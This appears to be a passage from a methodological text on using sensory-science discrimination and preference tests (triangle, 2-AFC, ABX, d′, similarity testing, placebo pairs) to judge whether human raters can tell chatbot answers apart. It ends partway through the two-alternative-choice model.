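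A correct answer in either test means that the rater found a difference between the sources, but that difference might only be formatting. Qiu and colleagues measured how alike different models' answers are, on a scale where 1 means as alike as two answers from one model and 0 means as different as random pairs of answers. The score was 0.81 for sentence content but 0.24 for the use of headers. A rater who looks only for headers could therefore do well at telling models apart without reading the answers. The developer could strip out the formatting, but then raters would be judging texts that users never see.

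A rater's wrong choice is also hard to interpret. Suppose one answer from the old model recommends a trip to Lisbon and another recommends Porto, while the new model's answer recommends Lisbon. A rater who picks the Porto answer as the odd one out has noticed a real difference, but the scoring key counts that choice as a mistake.

In a same-source test, the developer could check that raters can match two answers from the old model when the third comes from a plainly different one. If they can't, their failure to pick out the new model means little. Harel (2016), in *Niépce-Bell or Turing*, takes a similar precaution in a test for machines that reproduce odors, which people have no general vocabulary for naming. In one version, people smell a reproduced odor and choose which of five to ten video clips shows where it was recorded. Some clips may be impossible to match even with the real smell,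 so Harel makes the final test conditional, requiring no more of the reproduction than of the original.

### Planting the difference

Another approach is to start with one text and change it on purpose. The developer then knows what the difference is and which version has it. Consider this short news item:

> The council voted 7–2 to close Mill Street Bridge for eleven weeks from May 4. Engineers found corrosion in two of its six supports. Repairs will cost $1.3 million, and buses will use Station Road.

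An accurate summary mentions the length of the closure, the number of corroded supports, the cost and the bus route. The developer can make worse versions by changing these facts one at a time, while keeping the length and style the same:

| Planted errors | Closure | Corroded supports | Cost | Buses use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | eleven weeks | two | $1.3 million | Station Road |
| 1 | fourteen weeks | two | $1.3 million | Station Road |
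| 2 | fourteen weeks | four | $1.3 million | Station Road |
| 4 | fourteen weeks | four | $3.1 million | Castle Road |

A triangle test would work badly with these summaries, even if all three were worded differently. If two give eleven weeks and one gives fourteen, a rater can pick the odd one without opening the article. A better test is to show the rater the article with two summaries, one accurate and one not, and ask which is more accurate. The rater may still notice that the summaries disagree about the closure and look up only that fact, but real chatbot answers disagree in this way too. The two summaries should be worded differently throughout, and each wording should be the accurate one in half the trials. Otherwise raters may learn which style to trust.

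The developer can also show one summary at a time and ask whether it contains an error. The version with no errors is then essential for measuring how often raters report errors that aren't there.

Some errors are easier to notice than others, so an error is not a uniform unit like the gram. Suppose raters choose the accurate summary 60% of the time against one error, 70% against two and 90% against four. If raters who miss the errors guess, the detection rates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Four equally noticeable errors, each caught independently 20% of the time, would give rates of 0.2, 0.36 and 0.59. Raters who caught only the wrong bus route, 80% of the time, would produce the original rates exactly, provided the developer had rotated the errors so that each appeared equally often in the one-error and two-error versions.

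Rotating the errors requires 12 versions, with one containing no errors, four containing one, six containing two, and one containing all four. Three wordings of each version make 36 texts. The developer would spread these across raters, since a person who has already checked the article will do better the second time. Reporting results for each error separately would show whether the bus route error alone accounted for the results.

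The four-error summary also helps show whether the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a difference, which ITU requires testers to demonstrate before it accepts a finding of "no difference". If raters miss a single error but reliably catch four, the single error was probably hard to notice. If they also miss the four errors, they may not have been reading the article.

A correct answer here means the rater can detect this kind of error under these conditions. The main weakness of planting errors is that the errors a developer invents may not be the ones a model makes. A model may, for instance, leave out the reason for the closure instead of changing a number. The ITU advises that anchors should resemble the faults of the systems under test. *Rethinking MUSHRA* applied this idea to synthetic speech with an anchor that had flattened pitch, slower speech and mispronunciations, as well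 as skipped and repeated words in 20% of the samples. The anchor scored about 20 out of 100 in the Tamil test. Raters who know errors have been planted may also search harder than they would in ordinary labeling.

Developers can also plant differences in style, for example by making an answer 20%, 40% or 80% longer, but it is hard to change only one thing. Qiu and colleagues took three pairs of answers with little meaning in common and edited both answers in each pair to have headers, bullet points, emphasis, and similar types of opening and closing. Raters scored these pairs between 3.6 and 4.1 out of 5 for similarity of form, compared with 2.7 for ordinary pairs with little meaning in common. They rated the edited pairs lower than the ordinary pairs for similarity of meaning, but the same or higher for overall similarity (2.1, 2.5 and 2.6, compared with 2.1). The edits to form may have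 made the answers seem more alike overall, though three pairs are too few to be sure.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Some tasks already have a right answer, so the developer doesn't need to damage anything. The developer can ask a model for many solutions to a programming problem, run them, and pair one that passes the tests with one that fails. The rater then says which one works. A correct answer means the rater can tell working from broken code, at least for problems like this one.

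The developer controls less here than with planted errors, because the two programs will differ in many ways. If working programs tend to be longer, a rater can score well by choosing the longer one. The developer can balance the pairs so that the working program is the shorter one half the time, but can't balance every clue. The tests may also miss a bug, which would make the scoring key wrong. The method doesn't apply to two poems, or to two working programs that differ only in readability.

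Open questions sometimes contain a checkable part. One pair in the homogeneity study answers a question about linear graphs, which are points joined in a line. The shorter answer defines them as graphs in which every point has two connections, then gives an example whose end points have only one. A developer could ask raters which answer contradicts itself. In an earlier study, 25 people rated both answers for quality, and the self-contradictory one averaged higher, 3.92 against 3.20 out of 5. The scores don't show whether the raters missed the contradiction or noticed it and preferred the shorter answer anyway.

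### Naming one aspect

A developer who cares about rhyme can ask raters about it directly. The rater reads three poems, all worded differently, two in couplets and one that rhymes irregularly, and says which one differs most in how it rhymes. The rater can no longer find the answer by matching strings, and the poems can differ in other ways without making the answer ambiguous.

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected about a million judgments of this kind on 24,342 sets of three images. For each set, a language model first wrote three variations of a description, changing five to seven aspects. For each aspect, two images were meant to be alike and one different. The different image varied between aspects so that raters couldn't choose the same strange image for every question. In a set showing a golden retriever, for example, the first image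 had the odd pose, the second had the odd lighting and the third had the odd trees.

An image generator then produced the pictures. Since it didn't always follow the descriptions, another model checked the images, removed aspects that didn't visibly vary and added ones that did. Five people judged each set by dragging the name of each aspect onto the image that differed most, or into a "can't tell" bin. In the test data, the researchers dropped any aspect that three or more people put in the bin. As an attention check, they included sets in which two images were identical, and discarded the work of people who failed.

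Two randomly chosen raters picked the same image 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. If raters had split four to one on every question, the figure would be 68%. The dataset's answer key consists of what people chose, not what the descriptions specified, so the 67.5% is not a detection rate. When one rater disagrees with four others about the "pose" of a dog, that rater may have missed something or understand the word differently.

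For a discrimination test on poems, the developer should fix the right answer in advance and have someone check it. In a set of three poems, one could differ from the other two in rhyme scheme, another in tone and the third in narrator. The answer is easy to check for rhyme scheme, because anyone can compare the line endings, but much harder to check for tone. If two experts disagree about which poem is the most cheerful, that question has no reliable right answer.

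A correct answer means that the rater can perceive the named aspect when told to look for it, but an ordinary preference task gives no such hint. Raters in the image study were also asked which picture was most different overall, and a developer could ask that question before giving any hint. The ITU advises against asking listeners to grade several attributes in one trial, because they can become overburdened or confused. That's a reason to ask about rhyme and tone in separate trials, although this makes the test longer.

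### ABX tests without a rater

In machine-learning papers, an "ABX test" may involve no people. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues, 2025) applies one to XLM-R, a language model trained on many languages. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A program then calculates whether X's embedding is closer to A's or B's, and counts a success if it is closer to that of A, the intended match. Random embeddings would succeed half the time.

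In the language test, X and A are in the same language but have different meanings, while B is a translation of A. For example, X could be "The train is late", A "I like soup", and B "J'aime la soupe". Since A and B mean the same thing, only the language can make X closer to A than to B. In the meaning test, A is a translation of X, and B is in the same language as A but means something else. For each pair of languages, the researchers used about 100,000 such sets.

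The same design would work with human raters. For the goldfish poems, A could be in couplets, B could be irregular, and X could be a poem in couplets about a lighthouse. Raters could not match X by its words or subject, so asking whether A or B rhymes the same way as X would test whether they hear the rhyme.

The machine version's scores describe the embeddings, though, and can't replace a rater's detection rate. A program compares every number in both lists, whereas a person may skim. Embeddings may also reflect different features from those people notice. With a newer embedding model, Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between embedding similarity and people's ratings of similarity in meaning. For form, the correlation was 0.14 and not statistically significant. The two answers about linear graphs had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but raters gave them 2 out of 5 for overall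 similarity and 1 out of 5 for form. A developer who used embeddings to filter out pairs too similar to tell apart could discard pairs that people find very different.

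## Running and scoring a discrimination test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters can tell couplets from irregular rhyme. Sixty raters each read three goldfish poems, all worded differently. Two rhyme in one way and the third in the other, and each rater is asked to pick the one that rhymes differently. Thirty raters pick correctly, when about 20 would by guessing. To turn that count into a detection rate, the developer needs to know that nothing except the rhyme revealed the answer, and how hard this kind of test is compared with others.

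### Setting up the trials

If A is a poem in couplets and B is an irregular one, a triangle test has six possible orders: AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB. The developer gives each order to ten of the 60 raters, so each kind of poem is the odd one half the time, and the odd poem appears equally often in each position. Without this balance, a habit of picking one position could be mistaken for an ability to tell the poems apart. For example, if the odd poem was in the middle half the time and every rater picked the middle poem, half the answers would be correct even if nobody had noticed a difference.

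The raters must also have no clues to the answer other than the difference being tested. Dellapina, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Flavonoid-Rich Extracts from Lemon and Orange By-Products*, used triangle tests to find out whether 23 trained assessors could tell cookies with added citrus extract from ordinary ones. The assessors sat in separate booths and received samples labeled with three-digit codes. Red lighting hid any difference in color, and the researchers then repeated the test under white light. A developer can likewise remove the models' names and any sentence in which a chatbot identifies itself, and show all the texts in one font. Running the test once with plain text and again with the original headers and bullet points, like the two lighting conditions, would show how much the formatting helps raters tell the texts apart.

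Every rater has to choose a poem. In the cookie test, an assessor who noticed no difference was supposed to pick a sample at random and note that it was a guess. If raters could answer "no difference" instead, a cautious rater who faintly noticed the rhymes might do so while a bolder one picked a poem, and the score would partly measure willingness to guess. Forcing a choice gives everyone who notices nothing the same one-in-three chance of being right.

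An ABX test needs similar precautions. Millet and Dunbar (2020), in *Perceptimatic*, played people short extracts from audiobooks and asked whether the third extract, X, matched the first or the second. A different speaker read X, so listeners had to recognize the speech sound rather than match an exact copy. Each person judged 190 sets and never heard the same two speech sounds compared twice. They answered on a six-point scale from "first for sure" to "second for sure", with no midpoint, and the researchers mostly reduced the answers to right or wrong.

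Millet and Dunbar also included 12 easy catch trials, some of which only required English speakers to tell "cat" from "dog". They kept 184 listeners and rejected 115 who failed at least three catch trials or didn't finish. A developer who excludes raters this way should apply the same rule to the people who supply the preference labels. Otherwise the test measures the detection rate of a more careful group than the one that supplied the labels.

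### Comparing the formats

The developer could have asked about the rhymes in several other ways. In a two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC) test, the rater reads two poems and says which has more of a named quality. In a duo-trio test, the rater reads a reference poem and then says which of two others matches it. In a same–different test, the rater reads two poems and says whether they are of the same kind.

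| Test | Chance of guessing right | Must the tester name the quality? | What the rater has to compare | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | 1/2 | Yes | Two poems | No |
| Triangle | 1/3 | No | Three poems with each other | No |
| Duo-trio | 1/2 | No | Two poems with a reference read first | No |
| ABX | 1/2 | No | X with two poems read earlier | No |
| Same–different | Not fixed | No | Two poems | Yes |

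Response bias is a tendency to favor one answer whatever the difference between the items. Linander (2018), in *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing*, explains that assessors in a same–different test vary in what they will call "same". A rater who calls nearly everything "different" will be right about most of the pairs that differ and wrong about most of the identical pairs. The tester therefore has to include both kinds of pair and can't use a fixed guessing rate. In the other four tests, a rater gains nothing by favoring one answer if the tester has balanced the orders.

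A 2-AFC test requires the developer to know what the difference is. For example, the developer might ask raters which of two summaries is more accurate, or which of two poems rhymes more regularly. Naming the quality makes the raters' task easier. The triangle test suits differences that nobody has identified, and ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis* (2018) specifies it for that use.

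Longer tests put more strain on attention and memory. ASTM International restricts the triangle test to products that don't cause too much fatigue or leave an aftertaste that affects the next sample. Three eight-line poems are manageable, but a rater comparing three 600-word answers may have forgotten much of the first by the end of the third. Unlike tasters, though, raters can easily go back and check. Extra samples don't always make a test worse. In the specified tetrad test, people sort four samples into two pairs by a named quality. Critics argued that its slight theoretical advantage over 2-AFC didn't justify reading or tasting four samples. *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* describes a large experiment in which the four-sample test was significantly more sensitive.

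### Correcting for guesses

Some of the 30 correct answers in the rhyme test were presumably lucky. If 15 raters detected the odd poem and the other 45 guessed, a third of the guessers, another 15, would be right by chance, for a total of 30. The general formula is

q = (pc − pg) / (1 − pg)

where pc is the proportion of correct answers and pg is the chance of guessing right. Here q = (1/2 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 0.25. If fewer than a third of the answers are correct, the formula gives a negative number, and the usual estimate of q is zero.

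The developer should also check how easily 60 people who were all guessing could have produced this result. The exact binomial test adds up the chances of 30, 31 and so on up to 60 correct answers:

p-value = Σ (from k = 30 to 60) C(60, k) · (1/3)^k · (2/3)^(60−k) ≈ 0.0056

C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are correct. Raters who were all guessing would do this well about once in 180 tests, so at least some of the raters probably heard the difference.

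How many raters heard the difference is much less certain. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 63% correct. It contains every true success rate at which getting 30 or more correct answers and getting 30 or fewer each have at least a 2.5% chance. Correcting both ends for guessing gives a q between about 0.05 and 0.45. A developer who reported only "q = 0.25" would hide that the data fit both a difference that almost nobody notices and one that nearly half the raters notice.

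Scores well below chance also need attention. In the cookie study, only 3 of the 23 assessors picked out the lemon cookie, both under red light and under white light, when guessing would produce seven or eight correct answers on average. If all the assessors were guessing, a score of 3 or lower would occur in about 2.6% of tests. The result may have been bad luck, but a score like that in a test with texts would be a reason to look for a feature that was leading raters to the wrong item, such as one poem of the matching pair being much longer than the other two.

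### d′ and the cost of comparing distances

The guessing correction puts tests with different guessing rates on one scale, but it doesn't account for some tests being harder than others. Sensory scientists account for this with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. In this model, a rater's impression of how regular a poem's rhymes are falls somewhere on a continuous internal scale. The impression varies from one reading to the next, following a bell curve. d′ is the distance between the average impression of a poem in couplets and that of an irregular poem, divided by the standard deviation of the impressions. At a d′ of 0 the two kinds of poem are indistinguishable, and at a d′ of 1 the two curves still overlap heavily.

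A psychometric function converts d′ into the expected proportion of correct answers in a given test. Christensen gives these three:

2-AFC: pc = Φ(d′/√2)

Duo-trio: pc = 1 − Φ(d′/√2) − Φ(d′/√6) + 2 · Φ(d′/√2) · Φ(d′/√6)

Triangle: pc = 2 ∫₀^∞ [Φ(−z√3 + d′√(2/3)) + Φ(−z√3 − d′√(2/3))] φ(z) dz

Φ(x) is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve falls below x, and φ(x) is the height of that curve at x. The 2-AFC formula includes √2 because the rater compares two noisy impressions, and the difference between them is √2 times as noisy as one impression.

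For a d′ of 1, the 2-AFC formula gives Φ(0.707), or 76% correct. The duo-trio formula also uses Φ(0.408), which is 0.658, and gives 1 − 0.760 − 0.658 + 2 × 0.760 × 0.658, or 58%. The triangle integral must be computed numerically and gives 42%. The duo-trio formula also applies to ABX if the rater chooses whichever of A and B seems closer to X.

| d′ | 2-AFC | Duo-trio or ABX | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
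| 0 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 52% | 36% |
| 1 | 76% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 92% | 75% | 60% |

The triangle test's lower guessing rate explains only part of the gap. A 3-AFC test has the same one-in-three guessing rate, since the rater also reads three poems, but the rater has to say which one rhymes most regularly. At a d′ of 1, raters would get 63% right in the 3-AFC test and 42% in the triangle test.

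The remaining gap comes from the strategy that the triangle test imposes. Suppose irregular poems make an average impression of 0 and poems in couplets an average of 1. On one trial, the two irregular poems strike a rater as −0.6 and 0.5, and the one in couplets as 1.0. A rater looking for the most regular rhymes picks the 1.0 and is right. A rater looking for the odd one out compares distances, finds that 0.5 and 1.0 are the closest pair, and picks the −0.6, which is wrong. Noise causes a mistake in 3-AFC only if it pushes an irregular poem above the one in couplets, but in the triangle test it can cause one just by pushing the two similar poems apart. Duo-trio and ABX also rely on comparing distances.

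Telling raters to pay attention to rhyme is therefore not enough to gain the advantage of 2-AFC or 3-AFC. If they are asked "Which poem differs most in how it rhymes?", they know which quality to judge but still have to compare the distances between poems. The question "Which poem rhymes most regularly?" also gives them the direction of the difference.

Triangle and duo-trio tests need far more judgments than a 2-AFC test. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level when d′ is 1, a developer needs a little over 20 judgments in a 2-AFC test, about 200 in a triangle test and about 230 in a duo-trio test. Small triangle panels often miss even a fairly large difference. In a calculation from course material by DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, a panel of 15 assessors with a d′ of 2 reaches significance only about 62% of the time.

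Adding a few raters can make a significant result less likely. In Christensen's example of a triangle test with a d′ of 0.9, 297 judgments give an 80.2% chance of a significant result, but 300 give only 77.4%. The number of correct answers needed for significance is always a whole number, so a slightly larger panel can need one more correct answer, and the few extra judgments may not make up for it.

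The same scale works for tests with response bias. Suppose a rater reads news summaries one at a time and says whether each contains an error. The rater flags 8 of 25 faulty summaries (32%) and 1 of 25 accurate ones (4%). These counts come from Linander's worked example of a food test. To find d′, the tester takes the point on a standard bell curve below which 32% of values fall, −0.47, and subtracts the point below which 4% fall, −1.75, which gives 1.28. A less cautious rater with the same d′ might flag 73% of the faulty summaries but also 25% of the accurate ones. The two raters distinguish faulty from accurate summaries equally well but differ in how much evidence they need before reporting an error.

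### Ennis's objection to detectors and guessers

Sensory texts often call q the "proportion of discriminators", as if a q of 0.25 meant that a quarter of people always notice the difference and the rest always guess. The sensory scientist Daniel Ennis objected to this assumption in a 1993 paper on the power of difference tests, and Christensen cites that paper when warning against the assumption. Jesionka, Rousseau and Ennis (2014), in *Transitioning from proportion of discriminators to a more meaningful measure*, acknowledge that the idea is intuitively appealing because it seems to tell a company how many customers will notice a change.

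The value of q depends on the test. A rater with a d′ of 1 has a q of 0.52 in a 2-AFC test, 0.16 in a duo-trio test and 0.13 in a triangle test. If q were the share of people who can discriminate, that share would fall from about half to about an eighth when the same people judged the same poems in a triangle test instead of a 2-AFC test. Linander describes a historical case called Gridgeman's paradox, in which assessors failed a triangle test but answered correctly in a 2-AFC test of the same samples. In 1979, the psychologist Jan Frijters resolved the paradox by showing that both tests gave the same estimate of d′.

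The objection matters for preference labels because a developer has to decide which q to put into the formula P(A) − ½ = q(θ − ½). Suppose every rater prefers either couplets or irregular rhyme, and picks whichever poem seems to have more of what they like. If p is the chance that a rater correctly perceives which poem is in couplets, and a share θ of raters like couplets, then

P(A) = θp + (1 − θ)(1 − p)

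This is the earlier formula with q = 2p − 1, the detection rate from a 2-AFC test. The raters who got 30 of 60 right in the triangle test have an estimated d′ of 1.47. In a 2-AFC test, the same d′ would give 85% correct and a q of 0.70, nearly three times the 0.25 from the triangle test. If 60% of raters preferred the poem in couplets, the triangle test's q would imply that 90% of those who could tell the poems apart preferred couplets, while the 2-AFC q would imply 64%.

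The higher q is right only if raters pay attention to rhyme without being told to. Some raters in a preference task may be thinking about the jokes or the length, and their choices would reflect the rhyme less than you would expect from their d′. For a rater who skips the second poem, the mixture of detecting and guessing still fits better than Thurstone's model.

### Showing that a difference is small enough

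A developer replacing a model with a cheaper version may hope to find no difference, but a triangle test result that isn't significant doesn't show that users won't notice the change. With five raters, the test needs four correct answers to reach significance, so it would miss a difference with a d′ of 2 about two times in three.

In the cookie study, Dellapina and colleagues chose three numbers in advance: the acceptable risk of declaring a difference when there was none (α, 5%), the acceptable risk of missing a real difference (β, 20%), and the size of difference they wanted to be able to detect (q, 0.4). These settings led to the panel of 23 and a threshold of 12 correct answers. Six assessors picked out the orange cookie under red light. This result was not significant, and the researchers concluded that the panel couldn't tell the cookies apart.

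Six correct answers rules out any q above about 0.18 at the 5% level. Eleven correct answers would also have fallen short of the threshold and led to the same verdict of "no significant difference", but would have been compatible with a q of almost 0.5.

A similarity test deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. The developer sets the largest tolerable q, assumes that the true q is at least that large, and claims similarity only if the raters do too badly for that assumption to be plausible. This switches the two risks, so α is now the risk of calling the models similar when the true q is at or above the limit, and β is the risk of failing to show that an acceptable replacement is acceptable.

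Suppose the developer of the cheaper model can tolerate a q of 0.25 in a triangle test, which corresponds to 50% correct. With 100 raters and an α of 5%, the developer can claim similarity if at most 41 of them answer correctly. The chance of passing is about 96% if nobody can tell the models apart, but only about 15% if the true q is 0.2, which is within the limit. To have a 90% chance of passing, the developer would need about 80 raters if q is 0 and about 1,900 if q is 0.2, because distinguishing 0.2 from 0.25 takes a lot of data. A developer who expects some raters to notice a difference should plan for the larger number or reconsider the limit before collecting data, since changing the limit after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of the test.

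A difference test and a similarity test can be run on the same answers, and both or neither may be significant. Exercises from DTU Compute include a triangle test with 40 correct answers out of 100. With a limit of 0.2, neither test is significant, so the data are inconclusive. In another exercise, 80 of 200 answers are correct and the limit is 0.25. Both tests are significant, so some people notice the difference but fewer than the limit allows, which is useful for a developer replacing a model to know.

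The limit has to refer to a particular test. As the rhyme example showed, a q of 0.25 in a triangle test corresponds to 85% correct when raters know what to look for, so it is a looser limit than it may sound. A developer worried about users who compare the old and new models closely should set the limit as a d′ and then convert it to a q for the test being used.

### Repeated trials and differences between raters

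So far each rater has answered once. Asking each rater several times is cheaper than recruiting more people, but pooling their answers can hide the differences between raters.

Linander analyzes an example in which 15 assessors each took 12 tests with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. They got 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 11 right, for a total of 70 out of 180, or 39%. The ordinary binomial test gives a p-value of 0.068, which isn't significant at the 5% level. But two of the 15 assessors got 10 or more right, which a guesser would do in only about one of every 1,800 sets of 12 tests.

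The beta-binomial model allows for such differences. It assumes that each rater has their own detection rate, and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In the version corrected for guessing, which sensR's *Beta-binomial and chance-corrected beta-binomial models for over-dispersed binomial data* sets out for users of that statistics package, a rater with detection rate q answers correctly with probability pg + (1 − pg)q. The two parameters of the beta distribution, a and b, determine the average detection rate and a measure of how much raters differ:

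μ = a / (a + b)

γ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

If γ is close to 0, all raters have nearly the same detection rate. If it is close to 1, nearly every rater either always detects the difference or never does, which is the kind of panel Ennis considered unrealistic. We can estimate γ from the data to see how close a panel is to that extreme.

For the 15 assessors, the estimates are a μ of 0.10 and a γ of 0.63. These values describe a group where most people have a detection rate near 0 and a few have one near 1, so this panel was fairly close to a mixture of guessers and detectors. The p-value for any difference between the products falls to 0.0004. The individual scores suggest that two people nearly always notice the difference, and a developer could give more weight to their preferences. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that one rater in ten notices the difference, or that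 every rater notices it a tenth of the time.

Raters don't always differ this much. In *A Statistical Agreement-Based Approach for Difference Testing*, Calle-Alonso and Pérez (2013) mention a study of cabbage in which the extra variation between raters wasn't significant and the simpler binomial model fit better. They recommend checking which model fits, because the two often give different conclusions about the same products.

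Pooling all the answers is still a valid way to test whether anyone notices a difference. If nobody does, all 180 answers are guesses, so there are no differences between raters for pooling to hide. The pooled test is less sensitive when a few people are much better than the rest, and its confidence intervals are unreliable because they are calculated as if 12 answers from one person came from 12 people.

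The beta-binomial results also need some caution, because the standard calculations assume large samples. Linander reports that with 20 assessors and two tests each, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them only about 1% of the time. In the example with 15 assessors, the confidence interval for the average detection rate includes zero despite the tiny p-value. For this reason, Linander supports the advice not to use repeated trials to show similarity.

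With texts, the developer also can't repeat the same trial, because a rater may remember the answer. Using 12 different sets of poems would avoid this, but some sets will be harder than others. If all the raters judge the same 12 sets, none can score higher merely by getting easier ones.

### Texts that differ in many ways at once

The formulas for d′ assume that raters compare poems on a single scale. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Estimating Thurstonian Discriminal Distances* (2020) covers only that case, and only when raters' impressions of both products are equally noisy. But two goldfish poems may also differ in tone, vocabulary and humor. Raters can try to ignore those differences if the developer asks which poem rhymes more regularly, but they can't know which differences count when asked to pick the odd one out of three poems.

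A multivariate model represents a poem's impression as a point in a space with one dimension for each quality, and every dimension is noisy. In a triangle test, the rater finds the two points that are closest together and picks the third. Each added dimension is another chance for noise to separate two poems of the same kind.

In *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (November 2026), Greengard, Hong and colleagues prove that if both kinds of item are equally noisy, the chance of success in a duo-trio test depends only on the number of dimensions and the distance between the items, measured in units of noise. At a distance of 1, raters would get 58% right if there were one dimension but only about 53% if there were ten. A developer who put 53% into the one-dimensional formula would get a d′ of about 0.6 instead of 1. A poor score in a duo-trio or triangle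 test of texts that vary in many ways is therefore weak evidence that raters can't perceive a particular difference.

Models of this kind have existed for decades, but they were slow to use because the chance of success in a triangle test has no simple formula in more than one dimension. Researchers usually had to simulate many thousands of impressions for each prediction. Greengard and colleagues show that shifting, rotating or stretching the whole space doesn't change the chance of success, provided that the rater's measure of distance changes with it. This cuts the ten numbers that describe a two-dimensional triangle test to four, few enough for a small neural network to learn to predict the chance of success. They fitted a model to 6,000 triangle tests in which one person compared colors. Their method took 0.3 seconds and had an error of 0.8%, while simulation took 44 minutes and had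 an error of 2.9%. At that speed, a tester could analyze each answer as it arrived and choose the most informative next trial.

Applying this to chatbot answers would take more work. Greengard and colleagues built their networks for the triangle test in only two and three dimensions, and each added dimension would need a new network. Their model also assumes that people give less weight to qualities they perceive less reliably, whereas a rater might focus on length because it is easy to see. The biggest problem is that a poem, unlike a color, has no known coordinates. A developer could get around this by deliberately varying two qualities, for example by giving summaries zero to four errors and making them up to 80% longer. Each summary would then have a known position in two dimensions, and triangle tests could show how far apart two summaries must be in errors, length or both before raters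 notice.

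## Measuring preference when some answers are empty

Unlike a triangle test, a preference question has no known guessing rate to compare the answers with. If 50 of 100 raters choose the goldfish poem in couplets, 30 choose the other one and 20 tick "no preference", some of the 80 who chose a poem may have had no preference either. Sensory scientists check for this with a placebo pair. They give people two samples of the same product as if they were different, and ask which one they prefer.

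### Preferences between identical samples

In 1980, Ennis and Collins mailed consumers pairs of essentially identical cigarettes, with A from the start of a production run and B from the end of the same run. People compared the two on qualities such as flavor, draw, aftertaste and how slowly they burned, and then gave an overall preference. About 40% preferred A, 40% preferred B and 20% had no preference. They tested four brands with 1,787 people in total, and the results agreed closely across brands.

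The even split is expected with identical cigarettes. Surprisingly, four in five people reported a preference even though they could have declined to.

Much of the later work came from researchers at Ewha Womans University in Seoul and the University of California, Davis. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of identical samples, mostly potato chips. About 30% chose "no preference", whether that option came first, second or third on the form. When the form had two or three different no-preference options, up to about 60% chose one of them. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans, but when the form had two such options, this was true only if people answered anonymously.

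In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) found a similar gap between Japanese and American consumers. Each person judged six pairs of grapefruit juice, and in three of those pairs the two juices were identical.

| Study | Identical samples | People | Chose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ennis and Collins | Cigarettes | 1,787 consumers | 20% |
| Jeon and colleagues | Potato chips, one "no preference" option | Americans | About 30% |
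| Hasegawa and colleagues | Grapefruit juice | 96 Americans | 24% |
| Hasegawa and colleagues | Grapefruit juice | 192 Japanese | 9% |

One explanation is that people who receive two cups and a form asking "Which do you prefer?" reasonably assume that the cups differ. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, tried to weaken them by changing the form. Some people stated a preference directly, while others rated how much they liked each sample, which implies a preference if the two ratings differ. A majority still reported false preferences between identical samples of chips, orange juice and cookies. Rating scales produced slightly fewer false preferences than the direct question, and a six-point scale produced the fewest. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the number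 of categories, not the wording of the labels. With only six ratings available, two samples that seem slightly different are more likely to get the same one.

### The identicality norm

If people report preferences between identical products, a tester should compare the answers for a real pair with the answers for a placebo pair, rather than assume that everyone without a preference will say so. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, call the expected answers to identical samples in a product category the category's "identicality norm", a term from Ennis and Ennis (2012).

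Suppose the norm is 40/20/40, meaning 40% for A, 20% for no preference and 40% for B. If 200 raters compare the two goldfish poems and split 100/40/60, the norm would have predicted 80/40/80. A chi-square test squares each gap between the observed and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results:

χ² = (100 − 80)²/80 + (40 − 40)²/40 + (60 − 80)²/80 = 10

The middle term is zero because the "no preference" counts match. If the norm were correct, a result at least this far from it would occur in about 0.7% of tests, so the difference between the poems seems to matter.

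That calculation treats the norm as exact. If the norm came from a different group of 200 raters, who split 80/40/80, chance could have affected both groups' results. A test that allows for this gives a χ² of about 5.1. A gap that large would occur in about 8% of tests if the groups did not really differ. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues show that a test proposed in the 2012 paper produces too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. They compare five tests and identify two that perform well at the sample sizes researchers typically use.

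A norm can also reveal opposing tastes that cancel out. If 46% of raters prefer each poem and 8% have no preference, neither poem wins, but the no-preference share is far below the norm. This suggests that some raters clearly prefer couplets and a similar number clearly prefer irregular rhyme.

But the norm has to come from similar people. Based on Hasegawa and colleagues' figures, 200 Japanese consumers would split about 91/18/91 on identical juices. A company that applied the American norm would expect 76/48/76 and wrongly conclude that the Japanese market was divided. A developer who hires raters through vendors in several countries could make the same mistake. The norm also depends on the form, since adding "no preference" options changed it so much, so the developer should use the same form for placebo and real pairs.

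### The two-alternative-choice model

The norm describes how people answer when there is nothing to prefer. The two-alternative-choice (2-AC) model explains those percentages with two numbers, one for the difference between the products and one for the rater's readiness to report a preference. Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, point out that a difference test with a "no difference" option is technically identical to a preference test with a "no preference" option, so the same model works for both.

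As in the earlier model of difference tests, the rater forms a noisy impression of each poem, but here the impression is of how much they like it. If they like one poem more than the other by more than a threshold τ (tau), they choose that poem. Otherwise they tick "no preference". The higher a rater's τ, the larger the difference in liking must be before they report a preference.

In this test, d′ is the average lead of A over B in liking, in units of the noise in one impression. The expected shares are

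P(A) = Φ((d′ − τ)/√2)

P(B) = Φ((−d′ − τ)/√2)

and everyone else has no preference. To work backwards from the answers, let z_A be the point on a standard bell curve below which a share P(A) of values falls, and define z_B in the same way for P(B). Then

d′ = (z_A − z_B)/√2

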